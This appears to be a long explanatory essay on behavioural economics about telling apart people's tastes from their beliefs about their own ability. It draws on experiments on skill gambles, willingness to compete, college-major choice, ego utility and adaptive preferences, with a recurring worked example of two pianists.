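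Even rational beliefs can be badly wrong about a particular person. In the example, one in nine of the accident-free drivers is a poor driver who has been lucky. Such a driver estimates her risk of an accident at 22% when it is 80%. So the usual assumption of rational expectations can hold for the population but fail for each member, if the observer knows more about the members' abilities than they do.

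### Markets and gambles that depend on skill

In a 1999 experiment, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had small groups of people choose simultaneously whether to enter a market. In one condition, entrants' payoffs depended on a random device, and in the other, on how well they did in a trivia quiz compared with the other entrants. *How Do Beliefs about Skill Affect Risky Decisions?* (Bruhin, Santos-Pinto and Staubli, 2018) reports that more people entered when payoffs depended on skill. Participants did not underestimate how many others would enter, so they weren't simply overlooking the competition.

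Camerer and Lovallo did not ask people how good they thought they were, so the extra entrants may have been overconfident or may have enjoyed being tested. A later experiment by Moore and Cain, which Bruhin and colleagues also describe, helps decide between these explanations. Compared with random ranking, an easy quiz drew more people into the market and a difficult quiz drew fewer, as the hard-easy pattern predicts. A general liking for contests of skill would not explain why the difficult quiz drew fewer people.

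In a market game, people also have to guess what others will do. Bruhin and colleagues avoided this in an experiment with 319 students in Lausanne. Groups of 20 took a 20-question test of pattern recognition, and each student's rank in the group set their chance of winning in a series of skill gambles. The top two students had a 95% chance, the next two 85%, and so on down to 5%. Nobody learned their rank before choosing. A typical skill gamble paid 140 Swiss francs (about $147) for a win and nothing for a loss. The students also faced luck gambles with the same prizes and stated probabilities.

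For each gamble, the students chose between playing it and taking various sums of money for certain. The sum at which a student switched shows what the gamble was worth to her. If she knew her rank, she would value a skill gamble and a luck gamble with the same chance of winning equally. The students also stated their beliefs about their rank, under a quadratic scoring rule. Grouped by test result, their average beliefs and valuations were:

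| Test result | Actual chance of winning | Chance they stated | Value of skill gamble minus value of matching luck gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 10% | 48% | +16.8 francs |
| Second fifth | 30% | 51% | +10.7 francs |
| Middle fifth | 50% | 53% | +4.5 francs |
| Fourth fifth | 70% | 56% | −9.7 francs |
| Highest fifth | 90% | 64% | −25.4 francs |

On average, the students were nearly right about their chance of winning, which they put at 54% when it was 50%, and they valued the two kinds of gamble almost equally. But their beliefs barely rose with their actual rank, so the weakest students took too many risks and the strongest took too few. Someone who knew the students' ranks, and assumed the students knew them too, would conclude that weaker students liked risk more. The luck gambles rule out that explanation, because they offered every student the same prizes with known chances.

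Part of the pattern in beliefs is unavoidable, because a student in last place can only overestimate their rank and a single test score reflects luck as well as skill. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, studied economics students' predictions of their exam grades. They found that less skilled students were more overconfident, but the relationship was much weaker after correcting for luck in the exam. This affects what the experiment shows about skill in general. It matters less for the gambles, which paid according to the test result, whether that result came from skill or luck.

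Bruhin and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the students' choices, by assuming that a student treats money and probabilities the same way in both kinds of gamble. The inferred beliefs correlated only 0.46 with the stated ones. Noise could explain some of the disagreement, but the assumption may also be wrong, because people may value a win differently when it depends on them.

### Betting on what one knows

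Heath and Tversky (1991) had already found evidence of such a difference in *Preference and Belief*. Their competence hypothesis is that people prefer to bet on subjects they feel they know well, even when they think those bets are no more likely to win.

In one experiment, 55 students answered four-option general-knowledge questions and said how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between betting on their answer and entering a lottery with the same chance of winning. If only the chance of winning mattered, they would have no reason to prefer either. Students who played for money bet on their answer 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or lower, and 55% of the time when it was at least 75%.

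Another experiment used 23 students who said they knew a lot about politics and little about football, or the reverse. They predicted the results of elections and games, and then ranked bets that, by their own estimates, had the same chance of winning. They generally preferred betting on their strong subject to a lottery, and a lottery to betting on their weak subject. But bets on their strong subject would have won less often than the lotteries (60% versus 69% of the time), because the students were especially overconfident about the subject they knew best.

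These results might only mean that the confidence ratings were inaccurate. Heath and Tversky therefore ran an experiment that didn't ask for probabilities. They asked 68 Stanford students to put a cash value on bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some students valued a bet that the air distance between New York and San Francisco was more than 2,500 miles, and others valued a bet that it was less. Because one of the two bets must win, the two values should average $7.50 if students valued bets at their expected payoff, whatever they believed about the distance. The same applies to an unfamiliar distance, such as Beijing to Bangkok.

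Students were willing to pay an average of $7.12 for bets on familiar subjects, nearly 20% more than the $5.96 they would pay for bets on unfamiliar ones. Beliefs can't easily explain this gap, because a student who thinks one side of a bet is more likely to win must think the other side is less likely to.

Heath and Tversky's explanation is that winning brings credit as well as money, and losing brings blame. An expert can take credit for a correct prediction and dismiss a wrong one as an upset. A novice gets little credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant after a bad one. If this is right, the £100 bet on the pianist's recital would overstate her confidence when she feels like an expert. In a variation of the first experiment, when students were 75% confident in an answer, they chose to bet on it 70% of the time, even though the alternative was a lottery with a 6% higher chance of winning.

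People don't always prefer to bet on themselves. In three experiments, Moore and co-authors (2010) found that feeling competent and disliking unclear odds have separate effects on choice. Participants preferred a lottery with clear odds when chance, rather than doubt about their ability, made the odds of a bet on ability unclear. A preference for betting on oneself can't explain the main result in Lausanne, where the best students valued the skill gambles at 25 francs less than the matching luck gambles. But that preference could distort the beliefs that Bruhin and colleagues inferred from those choices.

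### Choosing to compete

The best-known attempt to divide a choice into belief and taste concerns competition. Women hold few of the highest-paid jobs, and one possible reason is that they are less willing to compete for them. Niederle and Vesterlund (2007), in *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?*, tested this with 40 men and 40 women at the University of Pittsburgh, in groups of two men and two women. The participants added up sets of five two-digit numbers, without a calculator, for five minutes at a time. The experiment had four tasks:

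1. Everyone earned a piece rate of 50 cents per correct answer.
2. Everyone competed in a tournament. The best of the four earned $2 per correct answer and the others earned nothing.
3. Before a third round of sums, each participant chose between the piece rate and the tournament. Those who chose the tournament had to beat the scores that the rest of their group had achieved in the second task.
4. Each participant chose which of the two schemes to apply to their score from the first task, without doing any more sums.

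Participants knew their own scores but not anyone else's. At the end, they guessed their ranks in the first two tasks and earned $1 for each correct guess. The experimenters then drew one of the four tasks at random and paid everyone for it.

In the second task, women solved 11.8 problems on average and men solved 12.1, a difference well within chance. Since the tournament paid four times as much per answer, a participant who cared only about average earnings should have entered if their chance of winning was above 25%. By that standard, 30% of the women and 30% of the men clearly should have entered, and for a few more the two options were about equally good. In fact, 35% of the women and 73% of the men entered. Even the best-performing quarter of women entered less often than the worst-performing quarter of men.

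The men were also more confident. Thirty of the 40 men guessed that they had come first in their group in the second task, compared with 17 of the 40 women. Both men and women overplaced themselves, which fits the hard-easy pattern, since the sums were simple. A rational population can contain many people who think they are probably the best, so the guesses alone don't prove irrationality. But the difference between men and women is harder to explain this way, because they had performed almost identically and had seen only their own results.

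To find out how much of the difference in entry came from confidence, Niederle and Vesterlund compared men and women who had performed equally well and then added controls one at a time. The gap in the probability of entering, for someone who had solved 13 problems, changed as follows:

| Held constant | Remaining gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Performance | 37.9 percentage points |
| Performance and guessed rank | 27.8 points |
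| Performance, guessed rank and choice in the fourth task | 16.2 points |

The last control is clever because confidence, attitudes to risk and reluctance to learn one's rank can all affect the fourth task as much as the third, but only the third requires the participant to compete again. Niederle and Vesterlund therefore attributed the remaining 16.2 points, or 43% of the original gap, largely to a difference in how much men and women like performing in a competition.

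In the fourth task, 55% of men but only 25% of women submitted their old score to a tournament. Most of this gap disappeared among men and women who guessed the same rank for themselves, which suggests that confidence mattered more than attitudes toward risk. In Lausanne, by contrast, men and women did not differ in how they valued skill gambles compared with luck gambles.

### How much of the remainder is taste?

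The 43% is what the controls left unexplained, so it is only as reliable as the controls. A guessed rank from first to fourth is a crude measure of confidence. Some of the 30 men who guessed they ranked first may have been almost certain, while others may have thought they had a 40% chance.

Suppose men and women enjoy competing equally, and only confidence determines who enters. Controlling for a perfect measure of confidence would then remove the whole gap in entry. But suppose only 57% of the variation in the measure among people of the same sex reflects real differences in confidence, and the rest is noise. In a simple linear model, controlling for that measure would remove only 57% of the gap. The remaining 43% would look like a difference in taste, even though there is none. Niederle and Vesterlund's figures fit this concern. They note that the choice in the fourth task also measures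 confidence, and adding it reduced the gap by another 11.6 points.

One remedy for measurement error is to measure the same thing twice. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, whatever the measurements have in common reflects the real quantity. Feld and colleagues corrected their estimates by using students' grade averages as a second measure of the skill an exam tests. Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv did the same for competition in *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019), using repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. Once they corrected for noise, differences in confidence and attitudes to risk accounted for the gap between men and women in choosing to compete. Roel van Veldhuizen reached the same conclusion in *Gender Differences in Tournament Choices* (2022), with an experiment designed to separate the explanations without relying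 on statistical controls.

Niederle and Vesterlund had given reasons to think that attitudes to risk were unimportant. A participant who solved 14 problems had about a 47% chance of winning $28 in the tournament, against a certain $7 from the piece rate. Eight of the 12 women who did at least this well turned down this gamble or a better one, compared with three of the 12 men. If the women knew their chances, only extreme caution would explain this, but they had to estimate them. A woman who put her chance at 30% would expect $8.40 on average from the tournament, so mild caution would be enough for her to prefer the certain $7. Attitudes to risk and confidence can therefore combine to produce a gap that neither would produce alone.

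### Putting a price on the tournament

Even a better measure of people's confidence in their past scores would not show how well they expect to do next. The rank guesses and the fourth task both concern past scores, while the decision to enter depends on a future one. Men might expect to improve more than women do, or women might expect to do worse under pressure. Niederle and Vesterlund acknowledged that their method would count any such difference as taste. They found no sign that those who entered went on to perform better, but entrants may still have expected to improve.

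Chen, Dutz and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Willingness-to-Pay to Decompose Beliefs and Preferences that Determine Selection into Competition*, found that the original design places no useful limits on estimates of people's taste for competition if people may believe anything about their future performance. A man who enters the tournament may love competing, or he may dislike it but feel sure of winning. The finding that more men choose the tournament still holds, but the design can't establish how much of that gap comes from confidence and how much from taste.

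Their solution is to ask what the tournament is worth at different rates of pay. In their model:

value of tournament = (believed chance of winning × expected score if she wins) × pay per answer + taste

Taste here means everything about competing except the money, including the effort, the excitement and how it feels to learn that one has lost. Suppose a woman values the tournament at $9 when it pays $2 per correct answer and at $17 when it pays $4. The extra $2 per answer adds $8 to its value, so she expects to be paid for four answers on average. She might expect a one-third chance of winning with 12 correct answers. At the lower rate, those four answers are worth $8, and the remaining $1 is her taste for competing. The recital prize separated the two pianists in the same way.

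Real choices give ranges instead of exact values. If the woman's choices show only that she values the first tournament at between $8 and $10 and the second at between $16 and $18, she expects to be paid for between three and five answers. Her taste for competing could then be worth anything from −$2 to $4, so we can't tell whether she likes or dislikes it. A larger difference in pay between the tournaments narrows this range. If the second tournament pays $10 per answer and she values it at between $40 and $42, her taste must be worth between −$0.50 and $2.50. Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity to a range but don't give its exact value.

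The method can't separate the effort of doing the sums from the feeling of winning or losing, because both are part of taste. It also can't separate the believed chance of winning from the expected score when the winner is paid per answer. Chen and colleagues therefore added a tournament that pays the winner a fixed prize. As the prize increases, the tournament's value to a participant rises at a rate equal to their believed chance of winning.

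In Chen and colleagues' experiment, men again valued competition more than women did, and the difference was larger for future performances than for past ones. But the researchers found no evidence that men and women differed systematically in their taste for competing, and women's taste for it was positive. Men valued competition more because they were more overconfident about winning a future tournament, especially men of low ability.

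This agrees with Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv and with van Veldhuizen that the gap can arise without a difference in taste, but the findings on risk differ. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's attitudes to risk, and these attitudes did not predict how much people valued the tournament. Their calculations assume that participants are risk-neutral, which fitted the vast majority of choices.

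The result also depends on the assumption that how much a person enjoys competing doesn't change with the pay. If a contest becomes more exciting as the prize grows, some of that excitement will raise the tournament's value in proportion to the pay, and the method will count it as confidence. Men who enjoy high stakes would then look like men who expect to win. Later researchers have used Niederle and Vesterlund's design to compare people by family structure, social class and ethnicity. Any difference in taste they infer from it may, as in the original study, partly reflect beliefs about future performance.

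## Does it help to ask people what they expect of themselves?

Chen and colleagues could separate confidence from taste because they set the prizes themselves. Researchers can rarely do this outside a laboratory. They can't, for example, double engineers' pay for a year to see which students become more interested in engineering. Manski proposed the simpler remedy of asking people how likely they think the possible results of their choices are, and analysing the answers together with the choices. Economists call these answers elicited expectations.

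In 2004, Manski knew of only one published study that had used stated probabilities to estimate a model of choice, and its subjects were playing a laboratory game. Many more have followed, and *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) surveys them. In one of its examples, someone who saves a lot for retirement may be patient, or may expect the government to cut state pensions. Researchers who have only savings records need restrictive assumptions to tell these two explanations apart, but they can relax those assumptions if they also ask people what pension they expect.

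### From stated chances to preferences

In the case of the pianists, a researcher who doesn't ask has to assume some chance of success for each of them. A researcher who asks can use the chance that each pianist states, written p̂. If the temperature is 1 and the easy piece is worth 4, the softmax rule gives:

log [P(hard piece) / P(easy piece)] = a + u × p̂ − 4

As before, a is the value of the attempt and u the additional value of success. These two preferences are the only unknowns left. Suppose the attempt has no value in itself, so a is zero. The doubtful pianist states a 30% chance of success and plays the hard piece at 27% of her recitals. Her log-odds of playing it are therefore −1, so her u must be 10. The lukewarm pianist plays the piece equally often but states an 80% chance, so her u is 3.75. The stated chances don't have to be accurate. The calculation works even if the doubtful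 pianist would really succeed nine times in ten, because she acts on the 30% figure.

If a is also unknown, one stated chance per person is not enough. These two pianists play the hard piece equally often, although one states a 30% chance of success and the other 80%. A researcher who compared them and assumed that they had the same preferences would wrongly conclude that success is worth nothing to either of them and that the attempt is worth 3. Manski acknowledged that even with data on expectations, researchers need untestable assumptions about how preferences vary between people.

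It is safer to follow each pianist through a change in her own beliefs. Her choices before and after lessons can reveal both a and u, as in the earlier example, but only if the researcher knows what she believed each time, which she can report by stating her chances. Anything about a pianist that stays the same, including the value she places on the attempt, cancels out when the researcher subtracts her earlier answers from her later ones. But the lessons must change only her beliefs. If they also made her enjoy difficult music more, the researcher would count the extra enjoyment as part of the value of success.

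### An experiment on college majors

Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, used this approach with 488 students at New York University. Their online survey, which took about 90 minutes, sorted majors into four categories and treated never graduating as a fifth. Students gave the percentage chance that they would end up in each category. They also estimated what they would earn at several ages in each one, including those they didn't intend to choose. To measure believed ability, the researchers asked students where they would rank, on a scale of 1 to 100, among everyone who ends up in each category.

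The researchers then showed the students official statistics on 30-year-old Americans, such as the average full-time earnings of men and women with each kind of degree. Many students had been badly wrong. On average, they had overestimated the earnings of women with economics or business degrees by 31%, and those of men with such degrees by 17%. After reading the statistics, the students answered the questions about themselves again. This design is known as an information experiment. The table gives their average first answers, with the average change in brackets:

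| | Own ability rank (100 is best) | Own expected earnings at 30 | Chance of ending up there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics or business | 62 (+6) | $126,900 (−12%) | 30.4% (+1.2 points) |
| Engineering or computer science | 50 (+11) | $97,800 (−3%) | 6.7% (+2.3 points) |
| Humanities, arts and other social sciences | 72 (+3) | $68,700 (+3%) | 42.6% (−3.9 points) |
| Natural sciences or maths | 61 (+5) | $93,400 (−1%) | 18.2% (+0.4 points) |
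| Never graduating | 61 (+8) | $39,300 (+33%) | 2.4% (+0.1 points) |

When students learned that graduates earn more or less on average than they had thought, they adjusted their own expected earnings in the same direction, but only slightly. A student who had underestimated graduates' average earnings by 10% raised their own expected earnings by about 0.8%. Wiswall and Zafar suggest that students rely on private knowledge of their own abilities and prospects, which national averages don't reflect.

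About a third of the students did not change their chances of choosing any major. Among the rest, expected earnings can't explain the average shift, because students moved away from the humanities even though they now expected to earn slightly more there and less in economics. Wiswall and Zafar therefore removed the average shift for each major and checked whether the students who had revised their earnings expectations the most had also revised their plans the most.

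Comparing different students suggests a much larger effect. Suppose one student expects a major to pay twice as much, relative to the humanities, as another student does. Based on the students' first answers, the more optimistic student would typically give that major about three times the odds. But when the same student's expectation doubles, Wiswall and Zafar's estimates imply that the odds rise by only about 11%, or 21% excluding answers that changed by more than $50,000. The 11% figure is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

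Wiswall and Zafar's explanation is that students who like a subject also tend to expect higher earnings from it. Comparing students with one another therefore overstates how much they care about money, because some of the apparent effect of earnings comes from liking the subject. Subtracting each student's first answers from their second removes the effect of this liking, provided it hasn't changed in between. That assumption is more plausible here than in most surveys, because students gave the two sets of answers only minutes apart, compared with months or years in earlier studies.

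The method also requires that the statistics did not change students' minds about anything the survey left out. If learning that engineers are well paid also made engineering seem more prestigious, the estimated effect of money would include the appeal of prestige. Wiswall and Zafar couldn't test for this directly, so they asked about many other consequences of each major, including working hours and marriage prospects.

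### How much was taste?

Wiswall and Zafar used all these answers to estimate how much each consideration mattered. They began with an imaginary version of each student who had the same beliefs and tastes for every major as for the humanities, and who was therefore equally likely to choose any of them. They then put the student's real beliefs and tastes back one at a time. The table shows how each step changed the average odds of choosing a major over the humanities, starting from odds of 1:

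| | Expected earnings | Believed ability | Hours and marriage | Taste | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics or business | +0.040 | −0.027 | +0.013 | −0.266 | 0.759 |
| Engineering or computer science | +0.033 | −0.070 | +0.008 | −0.801 | 0.170 |
| Natural sciences or maths | +0.022 | −0.030 | +0.007 | −0.555 | 0.443 |

Students' beliefs about their ability discouraged them from engineering more than expected pay attracted them, but both effects were tiny compared with that of taste. According to the model, doubling a student's believed rank in a subject would raise the odds of choosing it by only about 8%.

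Self-assessed competence may matter more than the survey suggests. Taste here means everything the survey's questions did not capture, including the cost of changing majors late in college. The ability question was also a poor measure of what students believed they could do. One student may expect to rank near the bottom of all engineering graduates and still be certain of passing, while another may expect to rank well but fear failing one compulsory course. As in Niederle and Vesterlund's tournaments, a noisy measure of confidence makes taste look more important than it is.

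The experiment gave students information about pay but not about their abilities, so its evidence on ability comes from a side effect. Students' rankings of their own ability still rose, by 11 points in engineering. Wiswall and Zafar suggest that students may see a link between how well a field pays and how difficult it is.

Students' scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, give another reason for caution. Among otherwise similar students, those who scored 100 points higher in maths had a stronger estimated taste for the natural sciences, enough to more than triple their odds of choosing a natural science over the humanities. These students may enjoy maths more, but some of this estimated taste may be confidence that the ranking question didn't capture.

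In an earlier version of the paper, Wiswall and Zafar analysed men and women separately. Women rated their ability lower than men did in every field, and these beliefs influenced women's choices more than men's, but taste was the largest factor for both sexes. *The Role of Heterogeneous Risk Preferences, Discount Rates, and Earnings Expectations* (Patnaik, Venator and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach by combining students' earnings expectations with survey measures of how they feel about risk and about waiting for rewards. Its model therefore doesn't have to assume that all students feel the same about a risky career.

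### Learning about ability

In *Parents' Beliefs about Their Children's Academic Ability* (2019), a field experiment in Malawi, Rebecca Dizon-Ross told parents how well their children were performing at school. The parents' own estimates had been wrong by more than one standard deviation of the children's scores on average. After learning the true results, parents increased the school enrolment of their better-performing children, reduced that of the weaker ones, and chose materials that better suited each child's level. Someone who had watched these parents beforehand, and assumed that they knew the results, might have concluded that they didn't want to treat their children differently, when they actually lacked the information to do so.

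Todd and Ralph Stinebrickner repeatedly asked a group of students at Berea College in Kentucky about their expectations. In *A Major in Science?* (2014), they found that new students were far too optimistic about completing a science degree, mainly because they overestimated how well they would do in science courses. Without the students' answers, an observer might think that those who left science had lost interest in it. In another study at Berea, the Stinebrickners attributed 45% of dropout in the first two years to what students learned about their academic performance.

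Gong (2020), in *Relaxing the Rational Expectations Assumption*, a thesis written partly with the Stinebrickners, used the Berea surveys to study the decision to enrol. Part of the value of enrolling is that students can learn more about their prospects and then decide whether to stay. Gong and the Stinebrickners found that students judged accurately how much they would learn about their future income but greatly underestimated their chance of dropping out, so they undervalued this option by 65% on average. But they were also too optimistic about the benefits of finishing college, which more than offset the effect of this mistake on their decisions to enrol.

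Gong also studied how long students work. Students who expected better grades from each hour of study tended to study less, so students who study little may be confident or may not care about grades. Gong inferred these beliefs from students' grades and how they then changed their study time, rather than asking them directly how productive they were. Assuming that students' beliefs were accurate would have made the effect of beliefs on study time look substantially larger.

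Applications to selective schools pose a similar problem. Suppose a family values a popular school at 10 and a less popular one at 6, and can realistically apply to only one. They think they have a 40% chance at the popular school and a 90% chance at the other, so they apply to the less popular one, which has an expected value of 5.4 instead of 4. If their true chance at the popular school is 80%, an analyst who assumes the family knows this will conclude that the family values the popular school at no more than 6.75.

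Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman studied real applications of this kind in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (2020). They surveyed families in New Haven, Connecticut, where the rules gave families a reason to consider their chances of admission when ranking schools. Families' beliefs about those chances were often wrong, and the beliefs helped to predict their rankings. They then used the stated beliefs in a model to compare New Haven's rules with a system in which families do best by ranking schools in their true order of preference. They found that families would be better off under the alternative system, whereas an analyst who assumed that families knew their chances would have concluded the opposite.

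### Supposing success were certain

Researchers can also ask people what they would choose if they were sure to succeed. A school might ask students whether they would take advanced maths if they were sure to pass. The same kind of question can distinguish the three people who behave identically at real recitals. If the doubtful pianist were sure of getting through the hard piece, she would choose it more than 99% of the time, and the lukewarm pianist would choose it 44% of the time. The woman who enjoys the attempt and doesn't care about success would still choose it 27% of the time.

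The answers can also reveal beliefs. The doubtful pianist's hypothetical log-odds are 6, so she values the hard piece at 10 when success is certain. At real recitals, she behaves as if it were worth 3. If the attempt has no value to her in itself, this implies that she thinks her chance of success is 30%. A researcher could check this assumption by asking how often she would play the piece if she were sure to fail.

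Many ordinary survey questions mix what people want with what opportunities they expect. Koşar and O'Dea quote one from the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, about people's chances of working full-time after age 62. They point out that where job offers are uncertain, the answer depends both on whether someone expects an offer and on whether they would accept it. Asking what people would do if they had an offer would isolate the second part.

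The scenario has to be complete enough for people to know what they would do. Manski warns that researchers often leave out information that people would have when making the real choice, so a single answer is only a guess. He recommends asking for percentages, so that people can express their uncertainty. In one survey he describes, researchers asked Americans aged 50 to 64 how likely they would be to buy optional Medicare insurance at 66, and to work full-time at that age, first if the monthly premium stayed at about $45 and then if it were $90. Researchers can use such answers to predict the effect of a price rise without any theory of how people decide, but only if people predict their own behaviour well.

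Small differences in wording can also change the question. When Dominitz and Manski asked students in Wisconsin about their future earnings with and without a college degree, they deliberately gave no reason why a student might end up in either situation. Students asked to suppose that they had chosen college might have imagined that something had made college attractive, such as better grades. Similarly, a pianist told to suppose that she has chosen the hard piece may imagine an evening when she is playing unusually well, and state a higher chance of success than she normally would.

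Certainty may also change how much people value success. Passing an exam that nobody can fail proves little, so people who want proof of their ability may lose interest when asked to assume they will succeed. Heath and Tversky's findings on bets suggest that credit for being right matters to people. A researcher could reduce this problem by asking about chances of 50% and 80%, which leave success uncertain, and comparing the answers.

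### How far can researchers trust the answers?

The probabilities people give for their own futures are often informative. In a study that Manski describes, researchers asked Americans in 1992 how likely they were to live to 75. Those who died within two years had put their chance at 45% on average, compared with 65% among those who survived. But some answers are far from the truth. Respondents to another survey put their chance of being burgled in the next year at about 16%, when only 3 to 5% of people were.

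Inaccurate answers are still useful if people act on them, but it's harder to know how to use answers that people may not act on. American 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20% on average, about fifty times the actual rate. If they behave as though the risk were much smaller, a researcher who puts 20% into a model of their choices will wrongly conclude that they care little about staying alive.

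People also round their answers, and some say "50%" to mean that they have no idea. If the doubtful pianist said "50%" for this reason, the researcher would calculate that success is worth 6 to her instead of 10. Manski suggests letting people give a range. If she answered "20 to 40%", the researcher could conclude that success is worth between 7.5 and 15 to her, which is less precise but includes the true value.

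Rounding to 0 or 100% causes a different problem. Before seeing the statistics, between 34% and 54% of Wiswall and Zafar's students gave one of these two answers for each of the four groups of majors, depending on the group. Log-odds are infinite at both values, so the researchers replaced 0 with 0.1% and 100% with 99.9%. A student who raised the chance of studying engineering from 0 to 5% therefore counted as making a fiftyfold increase. If the researchers had replaced 0 with 1%, the same change would have counted as a fivefold increase.

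To check for random error, Wiswall and Zafar later asked 115 other students about their expected earnings twice without giving them any information. These students' answers changed so little that random error would weaken the estimated effect of expected earnings by only about 1.6%. The check did not cover the ability rankings, and it can't detect an error that a person makes both times.

Self-justification could produce such an error. The lukewarm pianist may find it easier to say that the hard piece is beyond her than to admit that it doesn't interest her. If she says her chance is 30% when she believes it is 80%, her answers and choices will be identical to those of the doubtful pianist. Someone who has already chosen economics may likewise exaggerate how good they are at it. Paying people for accurate predictions gives them a reason to be honest, but researchers can do this only when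 they can later observe the result. They can't observe how a student would have done in a major the student never took.

Two years after the experiment, Wiswall and Zafar contacted some of their students again, and 115 replied. In the original survey, 18 of them had changed which major they thought most likely after seeing the statistics, and 14 of those 18 were now studying their new choice. This suggests that the revised answers reflected real intentions. But there was no comparison group that hadn't seen the statistics, so some of these students might have switched anyway.

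Even accurate data on what people believe now may not be enough to predict the effects of a new policy. Koşar and O'Dea point out that researchers who don't model how people form expectations have to assume that a policy leaves those expectations unchanged. That would be a poor assumption for a programme of free piano lessons, because its effect on the doubtful pianist depends largely on how quickly she comes to trust her progress.

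## Do wants and beliefs about ability change each other?

Every method so far treats how much a pianist values success and how likely she thinks it is as separate quantities. But people enjoy thinking they are capable, lose interest in what seems out of reach, and sometimes call something impossible when they are afraid of it. If wants and beliefs affect each other in these ways, knowing one may not be enough to work out the other.

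### Enjoying a good opinion of oneself

Köszegi (2006), in *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice*, modelled a person who cares about her self-image as well as about money. She chooses between a safe task that pays nothing and an ambitious one that pays 1 if she succeeds and −1 if she fails. Her utility in each period is:

utility = money + w × (1 if she believes the ambitious task would pay better on average, otherwise 0)

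Köszegi calls the second part ego utility, and w is its weight. The person gets ego utility from the belief itself, even if the belief is false and she never attempts the task. This gives her a reason to avoid the task when attempting it is the only way to find out how good she is.

Suppose a pianist values success with a hard piece at 10 and an easy piece at 4, so the hard piece is the better choice if her chance of success is above 40%. She thinks she is equally likely to be a strong player, who would succeed 80% of the time, or a weak one, who would succeed 20% of the time, so she believes her chance is 50%. She also gets 3 units of ego utility if she still believes afterward that she is good enough for the hard piece. If she plays it and fails, her believed chance falls to 32% by Bayes' rule, which is below 40%, so she loses those 3 units. The hard piece is then worth 5 for the music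 plus an average of 1.5 for her self-image, or 6.5. The easy piece is worth 4 + 3 = 7, because playing it doesn't change what she believes about her ability.

The table shows how often she plays the hard piece under the softmax rule with a temperature of 1:

| | With ego utility | Without ego utility |
|---|---|---|
| She finds out how good she is only by trying | 38% | 73% |
| She will find out whichever piece she plays | 73% | 73% |
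| She has tried once and failed | 54% | 31% |

An observer who knows that she puts her chance at 50% but doesn't know about ego utility will wrongly conclude from the 38% that she values success at 7 instead of 10.

The last row shows another of Köszegi's results. After a failure, the pianist no longer thinks she is good enough, so she has no ego utility left to protect and might regain it by trying again. She now plays the hard piece more often, even though she is less confident of success.

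Watching her before and after lessons doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose lessons make her 90% sure that she is a strong player, which raises her believed chance of success to 74%. One failure would now lower that chance only to 62%, so her self-image is safe and she plays the hard piece 97% of the time. The earlier method for separating the value of success from the value of the attempt would give 16.25 for success and −4.6 for the attempt, when the true values are 10 and 0. The
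 value of the attempt comes out too low because it includes her earlier fear of finding out that she is a weak player, and the value of success comes out too high because it includes the effect of losing that fear.

The second row of the table suggests a better test. If the pianist plays the hard piece much more often when she will learn the truth about her ability anyway, she was probably protecting her self-image.

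In Köszegi's model, wants also shape beliefs. Before choosing a task, people can collect as much free evidence about their ability as they like. Those with a low opinion of themselves keep looking, since more evidence might improve both their self-image and their decision. Those with a favourable opinion may stop, because more evidence could spoil it. Everyone reasons correctly from the evidence they have, but too many people end up believing that the ambitious task suits them. As w increases, this overconfidence grows, but people eventually become less likely to attempt the task, with the chance falling towards zero. The people who care most about being capable may be both the most confident and the least willing to try.

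### Confidence as a reason to practise

Confidence can also be useful to someone who takes no pleasure in it. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) models people who put off effort they had planned to make. Effort has an immediate cost c and brings a later benefit V with probability θ, which represents ability. The usual discount factor is δ, and a further factor β, below 1, reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. When planning ahead, a person wants to make the effort if θ is above c/(δV). When the time comes, she makes it only if θ is above the higher threshold c/(βδV).

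Suppose a pianist is considering on Sunday whether to practise on Monday. The effort of practising has a disutility of 3, success has a utility of 10, δ is 1 and β is 0.5. On Sunday, she wants to practise if it would give her more than a 30% chance of success. On Monday, the effort is immediate but success is still in the future, so she will practise only if the chance is above 60%.

She doesn't know whether her chance is 50% or 90%, and thinks the two equally likely. Her average estimate of 70% is enough to make her practise, which she values on Sunday at 7 − 3 = 4. If she took a test that revealed her true chance, she would practise only if it was 90%, so on Sunday the plan would be worth only 3 on average. This gives her a reason to avoid the test. Someone who saw her refuse it might think she didn't care how well she played, when she is trying to protect her motivation.

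Bénabou and Tirole use the same reasoning to explain self-handicapping, in which people create obstacles to their own success. In experiments they cite, people with fragile self-confidence chose to take drugs that would impair their performance before an intelligence test. Failing after taking such a drug reveals little about ability. An observer who assumes people act only to improve their results would have to conclude these people wanted to fail, or at least didn't mind failing.

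Confidence can also reduce effort. A pianist who only needs to pass an exam may coast if she believes she is very able, just as the more confident students at Berea tended to study less. She then has a motive to underrate her ability, which Bénabou and Tirole connect with what psychologists call defensive pessimism. Whether people overrate or underrate themselves therefore depends on whether confidence would make them work more or less.

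Practice also changes the pianist's actual ability. If confidence makes her practise and practice makes her succeed, her confidence will look accurate afterwards, even though it helped cause her success. A researcher then can't treat her actual chance of success as fixed and measure how accurately she judged it.

### Losing interest in what seems out of reach

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the term adaptive preferences for wants that people have unknowingly adjusted to what they think is possible. He used the idea to criticize the utilitarian view that a just society satisfies as many wants as it can. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he is convinced he can't have them. Elster also argued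 that if wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the standard could not help anyone choose between policies.

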